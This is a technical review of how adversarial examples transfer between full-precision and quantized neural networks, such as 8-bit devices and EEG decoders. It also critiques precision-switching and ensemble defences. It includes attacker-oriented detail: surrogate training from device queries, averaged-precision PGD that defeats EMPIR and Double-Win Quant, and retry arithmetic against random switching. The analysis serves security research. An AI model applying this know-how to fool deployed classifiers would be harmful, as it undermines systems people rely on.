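When the rounding errors Δ average to zero and are independent of the gradient ∇ŷ, the expected squared-error loss is the ordinary loss plus the average of (Δᵀ∇ŷ)². Training on rounded weights therefore penalizes outputs that change sharply with small weight changes. If the errors are also independent of each other and spread evenly over a step of width s, the penalty is (s²/12)‖∇ŷ‖². Using fewer bits widens the steps, and doubling the width quadruples the penalty.

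AskariHemmat and colleagues point out that this derivation holds for any noise with an average of zero, not just rounding error, so Gaussian noise of the same size should flatten the loss equally. The approximation is weakest at 2 bits, though, because the errors are large and depend on the weights.

Experiments support the flattening but don't establish its exact cause. AskariHemmat and colleagues trained nearly 2,000 networks and found flatter loss surfaces in quantized ones, although some earlier work had assumed the opposite. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) likewise argues that QAT favours flat regions because the loss there changes little when rounding moves the weights. *QDrop* (2022), which introduced the PTQ method used for QAA's VGG-16, connects flatness to the rounding of activations too.

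Random noise can also improve transfer directly. Gubri, Cordy and colleagues added fresh Gaussian noise to the weights of an ordinary ResNet-50 at each attack step in a preliminary experiment for LGV. Average success on eight targets rose by about 8 points, close to the 7 points that Yang and colleagues gained by replacing a 32-bit ResNet-34 with a 2-bit one. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the setups differ. Only a narrow range of noise sizes helped, and adding random noise to the input gradients instead of the weights did not help.

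A controlled comparison would start from one full-precision ResNet-34 and give several surrogates the same amount of further training.

| Surrogate | Weights | Activations in training and attack |
|---|---|---|
| QAA | 2-bit | Alternately unrounded and 2-bit |
| Matched noise | 32-bit with added random error | Alternately clean and noisy |
| Matched flatness | 32-bit, trained with SAM | Unchanged |
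| Extra training | 32-bit | Unchanged |

In each layer, the added errors should have the same variance as the QAA surrogate's rounding errors. For 2-bit activations spread evenly between 0 and 1, that means a standard deviation of about 0.10. The SAM-trained network should have the same sharpness as the 2-bit one. Each surrogate needs several training runs. The targets should include unrelated architectures at 32, 8, 4 and 2 bits, with both PTQ and QAT models among them.

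If quantization acts only as noise, the matched-noise surrogate should do as well as QAA on every target. If the surrogate learns something specific from rounding, QAA's advantage should be small at 32 bits and grow as the target's bit-width falls. An equal advantage on every target would suggest that 2-bit weights change what the network learns in some way that noise of the same size does not. QAA's gains are similar at 32, 8 and 4 bits, which is evidence against a benefit specific to low-bit targets but is consistent with either of the other two explanations.

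## Transfer to 8-bit models on devices, 2024 to 2026

*INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) describes 8-bit post-training quantization as the dominant choice for small devices. A network quantized this way closely matches its full-precision original. Adversarial examples made on the original fool the quantized network almost as often as examples made on the quantized network itself, unless the attack stops at the smallest change that works. An attacker without the original succeeds much less often, but at about the same rate whether the target is 8-bit or full-precision. A quantization-aware surrogate therefore helps little against 8-bit targets.

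### Direct attacks on 8-bit networks

In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto attacked three small image classifiers in 32-bit floating point and after PTQ to 16 and 8 bits. One classifies CIFAR-10 images, one detects whether a person is present in images from the Visual Wake Words dataset, and one recognizes diseases of coffee plants. Quantizing the models to 8 bits lowered their accuracy on unattacked images by at most 0.8 points.

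Five of the attacks work without access to the network's gradients. ZOO and two versions of the Square Attack use the class probabilities. The Square Attack adds random square patches and keeps those that increase the classifier's error. The Boundary Attack and GeoDA use only the predicted class, and GeoDA estimates the direction of the shortest path across the nearest class boundary. The table gives adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. For the last column, Costa and Pinto made the adversarial examples on the 32-bit network and tested them on the 8-bit one.

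| Attack | Direct, 32-bit | Direct, 8-bit | From 32-bit to 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 24.7 | 87.5 | 39.6 |
| Square, Euclidean limit | 47.3 | 67.8 | 56.3 |
| Square, limit per pixel | 6.1 | 82.3 | 29.9 |
| Boundary | 7.7 | 6.5 | 69.7 |
| GeoDA | 11.0 | 13.0 | 66.2 |

ZOO and both Square Attacks are much weaker on the 8-bit network. ZOO leaves its images unchanged, probably because rounding the input erases its tiny test changes. The Square Attack may fail because an 8-bit network also rounds its class probabilities, so many patches don't change the score and the search has no basis for choosing which to keep. In all three cases, examples made on the 32-bit network do more damage to the 8-bit network than a direct attack does, which is a sign of gradient masking.

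The Boundary Attack and GeoDA work about as well on 8-bit models as on 32-bit ones, but they must change the image more. The Boundary Attack's average Euclidean distance from the original image rises from 0.19 to 1.38. Costa and Pinto conclude that quantization moves images farther from the class boundaries, which generally makes 8-bit networks more robust.

Their results for AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning, contradict this. With a budget of 0.004, about one level on the 0–255 pixel scale, AutoAttack examples from the 32-bit network reduced the 8-bit network's accuracy to 9.8%. Even after rounding to whole pixel levels, these examples are at most about 0.22 from the original images. Most images therefore had a class boundary much closer than the one the Boundary Attack found.

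### Changes smaller than one pixel level

Costa and Pinto also report that examples made at full precision transfer poorly to quantized networks, but this is true of only some attacks. The table gives adversarial accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 for examples made on the 32-bit network. The second column converts the average change per pixel value into 8-bit steps of 1/255. EAD is a variant of Carlini-Wagner that also keeps the sum of the absolute changes small.

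| Attack | Average change, in 8-bit steps | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD | 0.16 | 0.0 | 36.7 | 68.7 |
| Carlini-Wagner, Euclidean | 0.24 | 0.0 | 34.2 | 75.7 |
| DeepFool | 0.27 | 6.6 | 46.1 | 78.4 |
| JSMA | 0.47 | 0.0 | 22.4 | 34.0 |
| AutoAttack | 0.78 | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.8 |
| Carlini-Wagner, largest change | 1.11 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 5.6 |

The attacks that transfer badly make very small changes. CIFAR-10 pixels take one of 256 values. If the network's 8-bit input levels match those values, rounding the input restores any pixel that the attack moved by less than half a step. DeepFool's average change is about a quarter of a step, so rounding would undo much of the attack before the first layer. A full-precision target would have the same protection if it received the image as an ordinary 8-bit file.

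Rounding the image can't explain why the attacks lose effectiveness at 16 bits, because 16-bit steps are about 256 times finer than 8-bit steps. Accuracy on DeepFool examples still rises from 6.6% on the 32-bit network to 46.1% on the 16-bit one. DeepFool and Euclidean Carlini-Wagner examples end up barely across the class boundary, so a tiny difference between two networks can put them back on the correct side. This would also explain why Boundary Attack and GeoDA examples transfer badly, although GeoDA changes images by about three 8-bit steps on average.

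Under PGD, the 32-bit and 16-bit networks lost accuracy smoothly as the budget grew, while the 8-bit network lost it in sudden drops on CIFAR-10 and the coffee images. Costa and Pinto attribute the drops to quantization shift, but rounding the input could produce them on its own. PGD tends to move most pixels by the full budget, so most of the rounded changes jump together from zero to one step when the budget passes half a step, and jump again at one and a half steps. The usual budget of 8/255 is eight whole steps, so rounding barely weakens an attack that uses it.

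Their second explanation is gradient misalignment. They converted the quantized copies of each 32-bit network back to floating point, then measured the cosine similarity between the copies' gradients and the original's. It was 0.99 for the coffee networks but 0.00 for CIFAR-10 and Visual Wake Words, at both 16 and 8 bits. The zeros seem more likely to come from a fault in the conversion or the measurement than from real misalignment. A 16-bit copy has almost the same weights as its original, and changes of about one pixel level would not have transferred so well between networks if their gradients were at right angles.

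### A surrogate trained on the device's answers

An attacker usually doesn't have the full-precision original, a harder case that Huckelberry and colleagues tested in 2026. They used two full-precision surrogates, a ResNet-50 and a MobileNetV1, both already trained on ImageNet, and fine-tuned each for ten epochs on the target's labels for 50,000 training images. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-50 agreed with the 8-bit target on 82.7% of images and the MobileNetV1 on 83.8%. Surrogates for a full-precision version of the target reached 83.0% and 83.4%, respectively.

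They then made adversarial examples from 1,000 test images with a budget of 8/255. The table gives the target's accuracy in percent.

| Dataset and attack | 8-bit target | Full-precision target |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 85.3 | 84.8 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 50.0 | 51.1 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 38.0 | 40.2 |
| Visual Wake Words, no attack | 86.1 | 86.5 |
| Visual Wake Words, FGSM | 73.4 | 75.5 |
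| Visual Wake Words, PGD | 75.7 | 74.4 |

PGD eliminated 55% of the 8-bit CIFAR-10 target's correct answers and 53% of the full-precision target's. A difference this small could come from the choice of images or the surrogates' training. On Visual Wake Words, FGSM worked slightly better on the 8-bit target and PGD slightly better on the full-precision one. Huckelberry and colleagues attributed these differences to randomness in the attacks.

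The attack is much weaker on Visual Wake Words, where it lowers accuracy by at most about 13 points. The paper suggests that a two-class task has a simpler boundary, so an attack must push images farther to cross it. The AutoAttack results make this doubtful, because on the same dataset, examples made on a 32-bit original with about an eighth of the budget reduced its 8-bit copy's accuracy to 2.2%. The two studies used separately trained networks, but if a budget of 8/255 were generally too small to push images across the boundary, the smaller attack should have failed too.

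A poor surrogate is the more likely cause. On Visual Wake Words, the surrogates for the 8-bit target were 70% to 72% accurate, compared with 85.6% for the target. Huckelberry and colleagues also consider this explanation, noting that 50,000 queries covered only about half of the training images and that yes-or-no answers give little information about the boundary.

It isn't clear how much the queries helped even on CIFAR-10. Its training set has exactly 50,000 images, so the attacker probably queried the target on images it was trained on. For such images, most of the target's outputs should match the correct labels, which are public, so the surrogate can learn little about the target's mistakes. The ResNet-50 surrogate matched the correct labels on 83.0% of images, about as often as it matched the target. A surrogate trained on the correct labels would show whether the queries added anything,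 but the experiment doesn't include one.

Collecting the answers to the CIFAR-10 queries would take between 0.5 and 3.4 hours on the three microcontroller boards in the study. Huckelberry and colleagues compare this with 9.3 to 67.8 hours for the version of the Square Attack that limits the change to each pixel. The Square Attack estimate assumes 1,000 images and 1,000 queries per image, so the surrogate saves time only if the attacker wants to alter more than about 50 images. However, the Square Attack needs class probabilities, which small devices rarely reveal.

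### Is the attack specific to quantized hardware?

Huckelberry and colleagues say they have proved, by comparing the attack with the direct attacks of Costa and Pinto, that its effectiveness is specific to quantized hardware. The table shows how many points of CIFAR-10 accuracy each attack removes.

| Attack | 8-bit target | Full-precision target | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate and PGD | 47.3 | 44.6 | Huckelberry and colleagues |
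| ZOO | 0.0 | 63.6 | Costa and Pinto |
| Square, Euclidean limit | 19.7 | 41.0 | Costa and Pinto |
| Square, limit per pixel | 5.2 | 82.2 | Costa and Pinto |
| Boundary | 81.0 | 80.6 | Costa and Pinto |
| GeoDA | 74.5 | 77.3 | Costa and Pinto |

The surrogate attack beats ZOO and both Square Attacks on the 8-bit target, but on the full-precision target it beats only the Square Attack with a Euclidean limit. The ranking changes because ZOO and the Square Attacks fail at 8 bits, while the surrogate attack lowers accuracy by almost the same number of points on both targets. This is evidence that rounding hinders ZOO and the Square Attacks, but it doesn't show that the surrogate attack exploits rounding. According to the paper, its CIFAR-10 examples transfer "equally well" to both kinds of target.

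Huckelberry and colleagues' explanation doesn't fit their method either. They argue that their attack is suboptimal against a full-precision target because it still treats the target as quantized. But the surrogate is an ordinary full-precision network, and neither its training nor PGD includes any rounding. The surrogates for the two targets differ only because they were trained on different target outputs.

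The baselines would be a weak basis for comparison even without this problem, because the networks were trained separately and had different accuracies, and the Square Attack's limit per pixel was 0.015, about half of 8/255. The comparison also omits the transfer results in *David and Goliath*. There, examples that the pixel-limited Square Attack made on the 32-bit network lowered the 8-bit network's accuracy by 57.6 points, and AutoAttack examples lowered it by 77.7. The attacker had the large advantage of knowing the original weights, but these results show that 8-bit networks were already vulnerable to ordinary attacks in 2024.

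### Decoders of brain signals

Rehman and Shafique (2026) ran a cleaner test outside image classification. In *AERIAL*, they attacked EEGNet and ShallowConvNet, two small convolutional networks that use EEG (electrical signals recorded on the scalp) to identify which of four movements a person is imagining. The data came from nine people, with separate recording sessions for training and testing. The results are averages over three training runs with different random seeds.

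Each 8-bit network started from the weights of its full-precision counterpart, so any loss of transfer can't be due to retraining from scratch. Rehman and Shafique simulated the rounding, which let them use the STE to run PGD directly on the 8-bit networks. They ran 20 steps from each of five random starting points, with a perturbation budget of 0.005 in the units of the standardized signal. Costa and Pinto had considered direct gradient attacks impossible under the quantization scheme used on their microcontrollers.

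The table gives EEGNet's accuracy in percent. Guessing would give 25%.

| EEGNet | No attack | Direct attack | Examples from full precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 57.39 | 22.83 | – |
| 8-bit, PTQ | 57.42 | 22.57 | 22.78 |
| 8-bit, QAT | 57.45 | 22.52 | 22.70 |

Examples from the full-precision network are almost as effective as a direct attack on either 8-bit network. Transfer works equally well in the other direction, and examples from the PTQ and QAT networks leave the full-precision one with 22.92% and 22.89%. Rehman and Shafique summarize such results as transfer efficiency, the accuracy lost to transferred examples divided by the accuracy lost to a direct attack:

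TE = (A_clean − A_transfer) / (A_clean − A_direct).

For the PTQ network attacked with examples transferred from the full-precision network, this ratio is (57.42 − 22.78) / (57.42 − 22.57) = 0.994. A ratio of 1 means the transferred examples work as well as a direct attack.

Transfer efficiency also tends towards 1 when both attacks are so strong that accuracy can hardly fall further, which could hide a difference between them. ShallowConvNet is less prone to this problem because the same budget leaves its 8-bit version with 42.08% accuracy. Its transfer efficiency is still 0.979 from full precision to 8 bits and 0.996 in the other direction.

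The similarity of the gradients explains this result. On inputs that both networks classify correctly, the cosine similarity between the full-precision and PTQ gradients is 0.998 for EEGNet and 0.996 for ShallowConvNet. It is also 0.998 for the QAT version of EEGNet. One would expect such values from nearly identical networks, and they add to the doubts about the zeros in *David and Goliath*.

Rehman and Shafique also tested pruning by removing half of EEGNet's weights and fine-tuning the rest. The pruned network was as accurate as the original and as easy to fool directly, but the cosine similarity between their gradients fell to 0.921. Transfer efficiency fell to 0.963 for attacks made on the original network and tried on the pruned one, and to 0.928 in the other direction. The experiment could therefore detect a change that makes transfer harder, and 8-bit rounding had very little of this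 effect. Within each type of compression, the relationship between gradient similarity and transfer was not consistent from person to person, so Rehman and Shafique don't treat it as proof that gradient alignment causes good transfer.

### Simulated and native predictions

Rehman and Shafique also checked their simulated results on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer, using TensorRT, Nvidia's software for running trained networks. They compared the classes predicted by the PTQ networks from one training run.

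| | EEGNet | ShallowConvNet |
|---|---|---|
| Same prediction, unattacked inputs | 97.42% | 94.91% |
| Same prediction, PGD examples | 97.84% | 94.98% |
| Change in accuracy under PGD on the device | +0.19 points | +0.54 points |

The device and the simulation classified 2% to 5% of inputs differently, but these differences nearly cancelled out, so the attack was almost as effective on the device. The choice of training run had a larger effect. Under direct PGD, the simulated EEGNet from this run kept 27.58% accuracy, 5 percentage points above the three-run average.

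TensorRT used 8-bit arithmetic where it could and 32-bit arithmetic elsewhere, including in one of EEGNet's convolutions, so the test was not fully integer. A network that runs partly in 32 bits may stay closer to the simulation than an all-integer one would. EEGNet ran about half as fast in this mixed mode as in full precision.

In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) measured how much 8-bit predictions depend on the processor. Shin ran the same 8-bit ResNet-50, with the same scale factors, on several processors and compared their predictions for 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Two processors that used the same integer routine agreed on all 1,000. Pairs with different routines agreed on 958 to 965, whether or not the pair included a graphics chip. In full precision, every pair agreed on all 1,000.

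The differences arise because the routines scale and round slightly differently when they convert their 32-bit sums back to 8 bits. Ordinary accuracy figures don't show the effect because about as many answers become right as become wrong.

This matters to an attacker mainly when an example is close to a class boundary. Such examples can be unreliable even without quantization. According to *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, Schlögl and colleagues had earlier produced inputs that receive different labels on different processors in 32-bit arithmetic. Attacks like PGD and MIM, which don't stop at the boundary, should be less sensitive to such differences than DeepFool.

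Some chips change the network much more than this. When Shin submitted an 8-bit ResNet-50 to Qualcomm's Hexagon processor, the chip did not use the scale factors in the file, and accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5% without any error message. Another manufacturer's compiler rejected the same kind of file. Both worked once each manufacturer's own tools had quantized the network. The 8-bit version that a researcher simulates may therefore differ from the one that runs on the device, even if both come from the same full-precision weights.

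### The room left for a quantization-aware surrogate

If a surrogate differs from its target only in precision, matching the precision can at best equal a direct attack on the target. In the EEG results, attacking the 8-bit network directly instead of using the full-precision surrogate lowers EEGNet's accuracy by a further 0.21 points with PTQ and 0.18 with QAT, and ShallowConvNet's by about 0.3 points. No surrogate can gain much more than this by matching the precision, unless the direct attack missed many examples.

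The AutoAttack results on images leave more room for improvement. Adversarial examples made on the 32-bit originals reduced the 8-bit networks' accuracy to 9.8% on CIFAR-10, 2.2% on Visual Wake Words and 9.5% on the coffee images, so even an attack that fooled these networks every time would lower accuracy by less than 10 more percentage points.

QAA isn't a particularly good match for an 8-bit target, because its 2-bit weights are much farther from the target's weights than the full-precision original's are. An attacker who has the original should use it instead, and round the finished image to whole pixel levels before checking that the attack still works.

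A better surrogate could help much more when the attacker doesn't have the original model. In the PGD attack by Huckelberry and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 target still classified 38% of the images correctly, and a better surrogate could reduce that figure. QAA might be one, but in tests by Yang and colleagues it helped about as much against full-precision targets as against 8-bit ones. An attacker targeting an 8-bit device would therefore use it for its better transfer between architectures.

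### Deployments that no one has tested

These results don't extend to 4 bits or fewer, where larger rounding errors and retraining make targets less similar to any public original. The tests at 2 to 4 bits in earlier sections used simulated targets, so there is no measurement of how well transferred examples work on a device that runs such a network natively. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) found inputs on which a 4-bit language model behaves differently from its full-precision original, which gives some reason to expect larger differences at 4 bits.

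Mixed precision is another gap. A developer may give sensitive layers more bits, or a compiler may do so automatically, as TensorRT did with EEGNet. In a more extreme case reported by Shin, a compiler assigned one part of an object detector to the accelerator in 8 bits and left most of the rest on the main processor in 32 bits. QAA's two activation states each apply to every layer except the first and last, so neither closely resembles such a target. It is unknown whether this difference affects transfer.

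No one has reported testing QAA on real integer hardware. A useful experiment would repeat the attack by Huckelberry and colleagues with three ResNet-34 surrogates trained on the same labels: a full-precision one, an ordinary 2-bit one and a QAA one. The targets should include the 8-bit network on the device, a simulation of that network and the full-precision original. If QAA beat the full-precision surrogate by the same margin on all three targets, its benefit would not depend on the target's precision. Huckelberry and colleagues used general-purpose microcontrollers, so the experiment should also include an accelerator such as the Edge TPU, running a network quantized with the manufacturer's tools.

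## Defences that combine or switch precisions, 2019 to 2026

If adversarial examples made at one bit-width often fail at another, a defender could run several bit-widths together or switch between them unpredictably. Researchers have built both kinds of defence since 2019, and have also tried training networks so that their low-bit and full-precision versions share fewer weaknesses. They usually tested these defences with examples made at a single precision. Attacks that accounted for all of a defence's precisions did much better in the two cases where researchers tried them.

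### Answering only when networks agree

Bernhard and colleagues followed their 2019 transfer measurements with a defence that combines five networks, one at full precision and four with 1-, 2-, 3- and 4-bit weights and activations. If at least m of the five assign an image to the same class, the ensemble outputs that class. Otherwise it gives no answer. The threshold m was 4 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for SVHN.

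The rule works because the networks agree more often on clean images than on attacked ones. When the 2-bit CIFAR-10 network classified a clean image correctly, the other four were also right 77% of the time. When an FGSM example fooled the 2-bit network, it fooled all of the other four 37% of the time.

The ensemble answered 87% of the clean images on each dataset, and 90% of those answers were right on CIFAR-10 and 98% on SVHN. For attacked images, Bernhard and colleagues report the "defence accuracy", the share that the ensemble either refuses or classifies correctly. It was 0.60 on CIFAR-10 for Carlini-Wagner examples made on the full-precision network. Combining this with the share of images answered gives a fuller picture, in percent:

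| Images | Refused | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 13 | 78 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 46 | 14 | 40 |
| CIFAR-10, BIM | 35 | 9 | 56 |
| CIFAR-10, SPSA | 32 | 9 | 59 |
| SVHN, no attack | 13 | 85 | 2 |
| SVHN, SPSA | 78 | 2 | 20 |

Refusals make up most of the 0.60. That may be acceptable for a door lock that can take a second photograph, but not for a car that must act on every image. On CIFAR-10, an attacker can stop the system from answering by making just two of the five networks disagree with the rest. In the transfer tests, the 1-bit network alone classified 64% of the Carlini-Wagner examples correctly.

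The ensemble also loses the memory savings of quantization. Its five networks together need at least 42 bits for each weight in the architecture, so an architecture with a million weights takes more than 5 megabytes. That is too much for the microcontroller that Bernhard and colleagues use as their example, which has 2 megabytes.

Every attack in the test came from one network at one precision. The choice of network still mattered. Carlini-Wagner examples from the 3-bit network lowered the CIFAR-10 defence accuracy to 0.42, and almost all of that 0.42 came from refusals. A stronger attacker would train their own copies at all five precisions and attack them together, pushing every copy towards the same wrong class, because the ensemble refuses to answer when its networks make different mistakes.

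### Voting across three networks

Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran (2020), in *EMPIR*, proposed an ensemble that always outputs a prediction, chosen by majority vote among one full-precision network and two low-bit ones, all trained from different random starting weights. The full-precision network is meant to preserve accuracy on clean images, and the low-bit networks to add robustness. The low-bit networks use at most 4 bits, so they add little storage. With 2-bit and 4-bit weights, the ensemble takes 1 + 2/32 + 4/32 ≈ 1.19 times the space of the full-precision network.

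Sen and colleagues attacked the ensemble directly with four methods. Three of them, FGSM, BIM and PGD, used a budget of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, about three times the usual 8/255. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Network | No attack | Carlini-Wagner | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, full precision | 74.5 | 13.4 | 10.3 | 12.0 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-10, EMPIR | 72.6 | 48.5 | 20.5 | 24.6 | 13.6 |
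| ImageNet, full precision | 53.2 | 9.9 | 10.3 | 10.8 | 10.3 |
| ImageNet, EMPIR | 55.1 | 29.4 | 21.7 | 20.7 | 11.8 |

The gains range from 35 points against Carlini-Wagner on CIFAR-10 to less than 2 points against PGD on ImageNet. The full-precision rows are a reason for caution, because an undefended ImageNet network that still classifies 10% of images correctly under such a large perturbation probably wasn't tested with a well-tuned attack.

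Part of the benefit comes from voting rather than mixed precision. On MNIST under FGSM, one full-precision network kept 14% accuracy, three full-precision networks together kept 31%, and three low-bit networks together kept 57%.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes an attack that defeated EMPIR on CIFAR-10. It averages the class probabilities f₁, f₂ and f₃ of the three networks,

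f̂(x) = [f₁(x) + f₂(x) + f₃(x)] / 3,

and runs 100 steps of PGD on the loss of f̂. This reduced accuracy to 1.5% with a budget of 0.031. The original evaluation had reported 13.5% with more than three times the budget and 40 steps. The averaged loss doesn't even match the voting rule, since an attacker needs to fool only two networks, but it worked well enough that the researchers didn't look for a better one.

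Sen and colleagues had also averaged gradients, but only over the networks that voted for the winning class. Once the attack fools a network, that network drops out of the average, and later steps may undo the change that fooled it. Averaging over all three networks avoids this problem. The two attacks also used different numbers of steps, so their results don't show how much each change contributed.

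The successful attack covers all of EMPIR's precisions, but it uses the defender's own weights. Nobody appears to have tested EMPIR against an attack built on three networks that the attacker trained separately. Such an attack would probably succeed on fewer images than the direct one, which succeeded on 98.5%.

### Switching precision at random

*Double-Win Quant* (2021) uses one adversarially trained network that can run at many precisions. The paper reports that when such a network is rounded after training, attacks made at one precision transfer poorly to another. The defence therefore uses a randomly chosen precision, both in training and when the network runs. *2-in-1 Accelerator* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), a companion paper from the same group, describes the algorithm in detail and presents a chip design for it.

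At each training step, the algorithm picks a bit-width between 4 and 16, generates adversarial examples with seven steps of PGD on the network quantized to that bit-width, and updates the shared weights. Each bit-width has its own batch-normalization statistics. The trained network processes each image at a randomly chosen bit-width.

The table gives accuracy in percent for a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Both versions had adversarial training, but the first always ran in full precision.

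| Attack | Full precision | Random switching |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.02 | 82.16 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 51.17 | 65.15 |
| Carlini-Wagner, budget 8/255 | 57.88 | 71.44 |
| Bandits, budget 8/255 | 59.75 | 71.75 |
| AutoAttack, budget 8/255 | 47.18 | 54.56 |
| E-PGD, 20 steps | 51.17 | 60.14 |

Bandits works without the network's gradients. E-PGD, which Fu and colleagues designed to attack their own defence, averages the network's outputs at all the candidate precisions and runs PGD on the average. It reduces the benefit of switching from 14 points to 9, so more than a third of the apparent gain depended on the attacker ignoring the other precisions.

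Some of the remaining 9 points may not be real. AutoAttack reduced the switching network's accuracy more than E-PGD did, even though Fu and colleagues describe only E-PGD as averaging over precisions. They did not report the obvious next test, which is to run AutoAttack on the averaged outputs, or any test with a surrogate that the attacker had trained.

Random switching is also weaker when the attacker can try again, which accuracy over single attempts doesn't measure. Suppose an adversarial image fools the network at 3 of the 13 possible bit-widths. It succeeds 23% of the time on the first attempt, but the chance that it succeeds at least once in five attempts is 1 − (10/13)⁵, or 73%.

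Fu and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to rounding noise, which they think protects the network from perturbations made at another precision. Because all the precisions share one set of weights, separate training can't be the cause. But rounding noise is an unlikely explanation at the highest precisions. At 12 bits, rounding moves a value between 0 and 1 by at most 0.00012, far too little to erase a normal perturbation. Rehman and Shafique's 8-bit EEG networks also started from the weights of the original networks, and attacks transferred almost perfectly between them and the originals.

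Batch normalization may account for more of the effect. Fu and colleagues keep separate statistics for each precision, partly to make the precisions behave differently, and they found that their training method widened the gaps most at the higher bit-widths. If batch normalization does contribute this diversity, an attacker's surrogate would need to imitate the different normalization as well as the rounding.

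### Patches at low precision

Adversarial patches, whose pixels can change without limit, are a difficult case for these defences. In *TriQDef*, Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2026) made patches on full-precision networks with the LAVAN and GAP methods and tested them on quantized versions. The table gives attack success in percent.

| Network and patch | 32-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
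| ResNet-56, LAVAN | 86.4 | 83.2 | 76.2 | 73.1 |
| ResNet-56, GAP | 84.4 | 56.7 | 54.2 | 47.9 |
| VGG-19, LAVAN | 89.0 | 85.6 | 79.8 | 77.2 |
| VGG-19, GAP | 95.8 | 59.7 | 48.7 | 40.7 |

On these CIFAR-10 networks, trained with quantization-aware training, LAVAN patches lose little of their effect even at 2 bits, while GAP patches lose about half. The claim that patches transfer across bit-widths is therefore fair for LAVAN but too strong for GAP.

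On ImageNet, LAVAN's success against the transformer Swin-S fell from 91.8% to 62.1% after PTQ to 8 bits. The paper doesn't explain this drop, which is surprisingly large because 8-bit networks usually behave almost like their originals. Against ResNet-34, success fell from 99.3% in full precision to 56.3% at 2 bits. In 2025, Guesmi and colleagues attributed the same ResNet figures to networks with QAT, but the 2026 paper attributes them to PTQ, so it isn't clear which method was used.

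Random precision training offers little protection from adversarial patches. In Guesmi and colleagues' tests, the LAVAN patch attack fooled a CIFAR-10 network defended with Double-Win Quant on 87.9% of images at 32 bits and 76.4% at 2 bits, about the same rates as for undefended networks.

Their first defence, QADT-R, trains a network on patched images while varying its precision. At each step it draws a bit-width from 32, 8, 5, 4 and 2, rounds the network to that precision, and also rounds the patch and the image. It adds random noise to the training gradients too, which is meant to make it harder for an attacker to optimize a patch.

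The purpose of the noise is doubtful. It affects how the weights change during training but is absent afterwards, so an attacker who differentiates the finished network gets a noiseless gradient. Removing the noise also made less difference than removing either of the other two parts. At 2 bits on CIFAR-10, LAVAN's success rate was 31.3% against the full method, 33.2% without the noise, 36.1% without the precision changes and 39.5% without the rounded patches.

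In the main comparison, however, the full method limits LAVAN to 28.5% at 32 bits and 19.3% at 2 bits. In the test of the method's parts, the figure instead rises from 24.8% at 32 bits to 31.3% at 2 bits. Guesmi and colleagues don't explain the difference. Both 2-bit figures are well below the 39.7% they report at 2 bits for patch-based adversarial training, an older method that trains on patched images at a fixed precision. The defence probably helps, but these results don't show whether it helps more or less at low precision.

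They also tested patches with sizes, positions and bit-widths absent from the network's training. At 2 bits, LAVAN's success rose only from 19.3% to 21.0%, compared with 39.7% to 65.3% for the older method. They tested these new patches one at a time and did not test a patch that the attacker had optimized for all the precisions together.

### Penalizing similar gradients

TriQDef tries to remove what the versions of a network have in common. One set of weights serves every bit-width, each with its own rounding parameters. Training has three parts:

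- A feature penalty discourages the versions from producing similar intermediate activations for a patched image.
- A gradient penalty does the same for the gradients of the loss with respect to the pixels.
- A training schedule starts with high precision and adds the lower bit-widths gradually, because 2-bit training is unstable from the start.

The deployed network runs at one fixed precision, so the defence adds no overhead after training. Training takes about 1.5 times as long as ordinary QAT.

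The gradient penalty treats each gradient as a picture. For versions i and j, it finds the edges in the two pictures, Eᵢ and Eⱼ, and summarizes the directions of the edges in small regions as Hᵢ and Hⱼ. It then adds

0.5 · D(Eᵢ, Eⱼ) + cos(Hᵢ, Hⱼ)

to the loss for every pair of bit-widths. The overlap D is 2ΣEᵢEⱼ / (ΣEᵢ + ΣEⱼ). If one edge map is (1, 1, 0, 0) and the other is (1, 0, 0, 0), D is 2/3. Moving the second map's edge to the third position reduces it to 0.

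Guesmi and colleagues chose this measure because patches transferred even though the ordinary cosine similarity between full-precision and quantized gradients was only 0.05 or 0.06. Bernhard and colleagues also found values near zero. The cosine for edge directions was 0.80 to 0.82 for every pair, which Guesmi and colleagues interpret as a hidden similarity that helps patches to transfer.

That interpretation needs a baseline. The entries of H are counts and can't be negative, so even unrelated examples can have a high cosine. Two long lists of random numbers between 0 and 1, for example, have a cosine of about 0.75. The measure also hardly varied across pairs whose ordinary cosine ranged from 0.05 to 0.25. Comparing gradients from unrelated images, or from two separately trained full-precision networks, would show whether 0.81 is unusually high.

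The success rates still fall sharply. The table gives LAVAN's success in percent before and after the defence.

| Network | 32-bit | 5-bit | 4-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 87.2 → 30.2 | 80.7 → 27.3 | 77.3 → 26.9 | 74.2 → 22.6 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 87.2 → 29.3 | 81.5 → 27.1 | 78.3 → 26.4 | 76.7 → 21.2 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 99.9 → 33.5 | 66.4 → 31.3 | 61.1 → 29.6 | 55.4 → 27.4 |
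| MobileNetV2, ImageNet | 88.4 → 29.5 | 59.4 → 27.8 | 55.0 → 25.1 | 49.3 → 23.5 |

TriQDef's largest reductions are at 32 bits, the precision at which the training patches were made. If the defence worked mainly by stopping attacks from transferring between bit-widths, it should help most when the precisions differ. TriQDef also trains on patched images, so much of the benefit may come from ordinary adversarial training.

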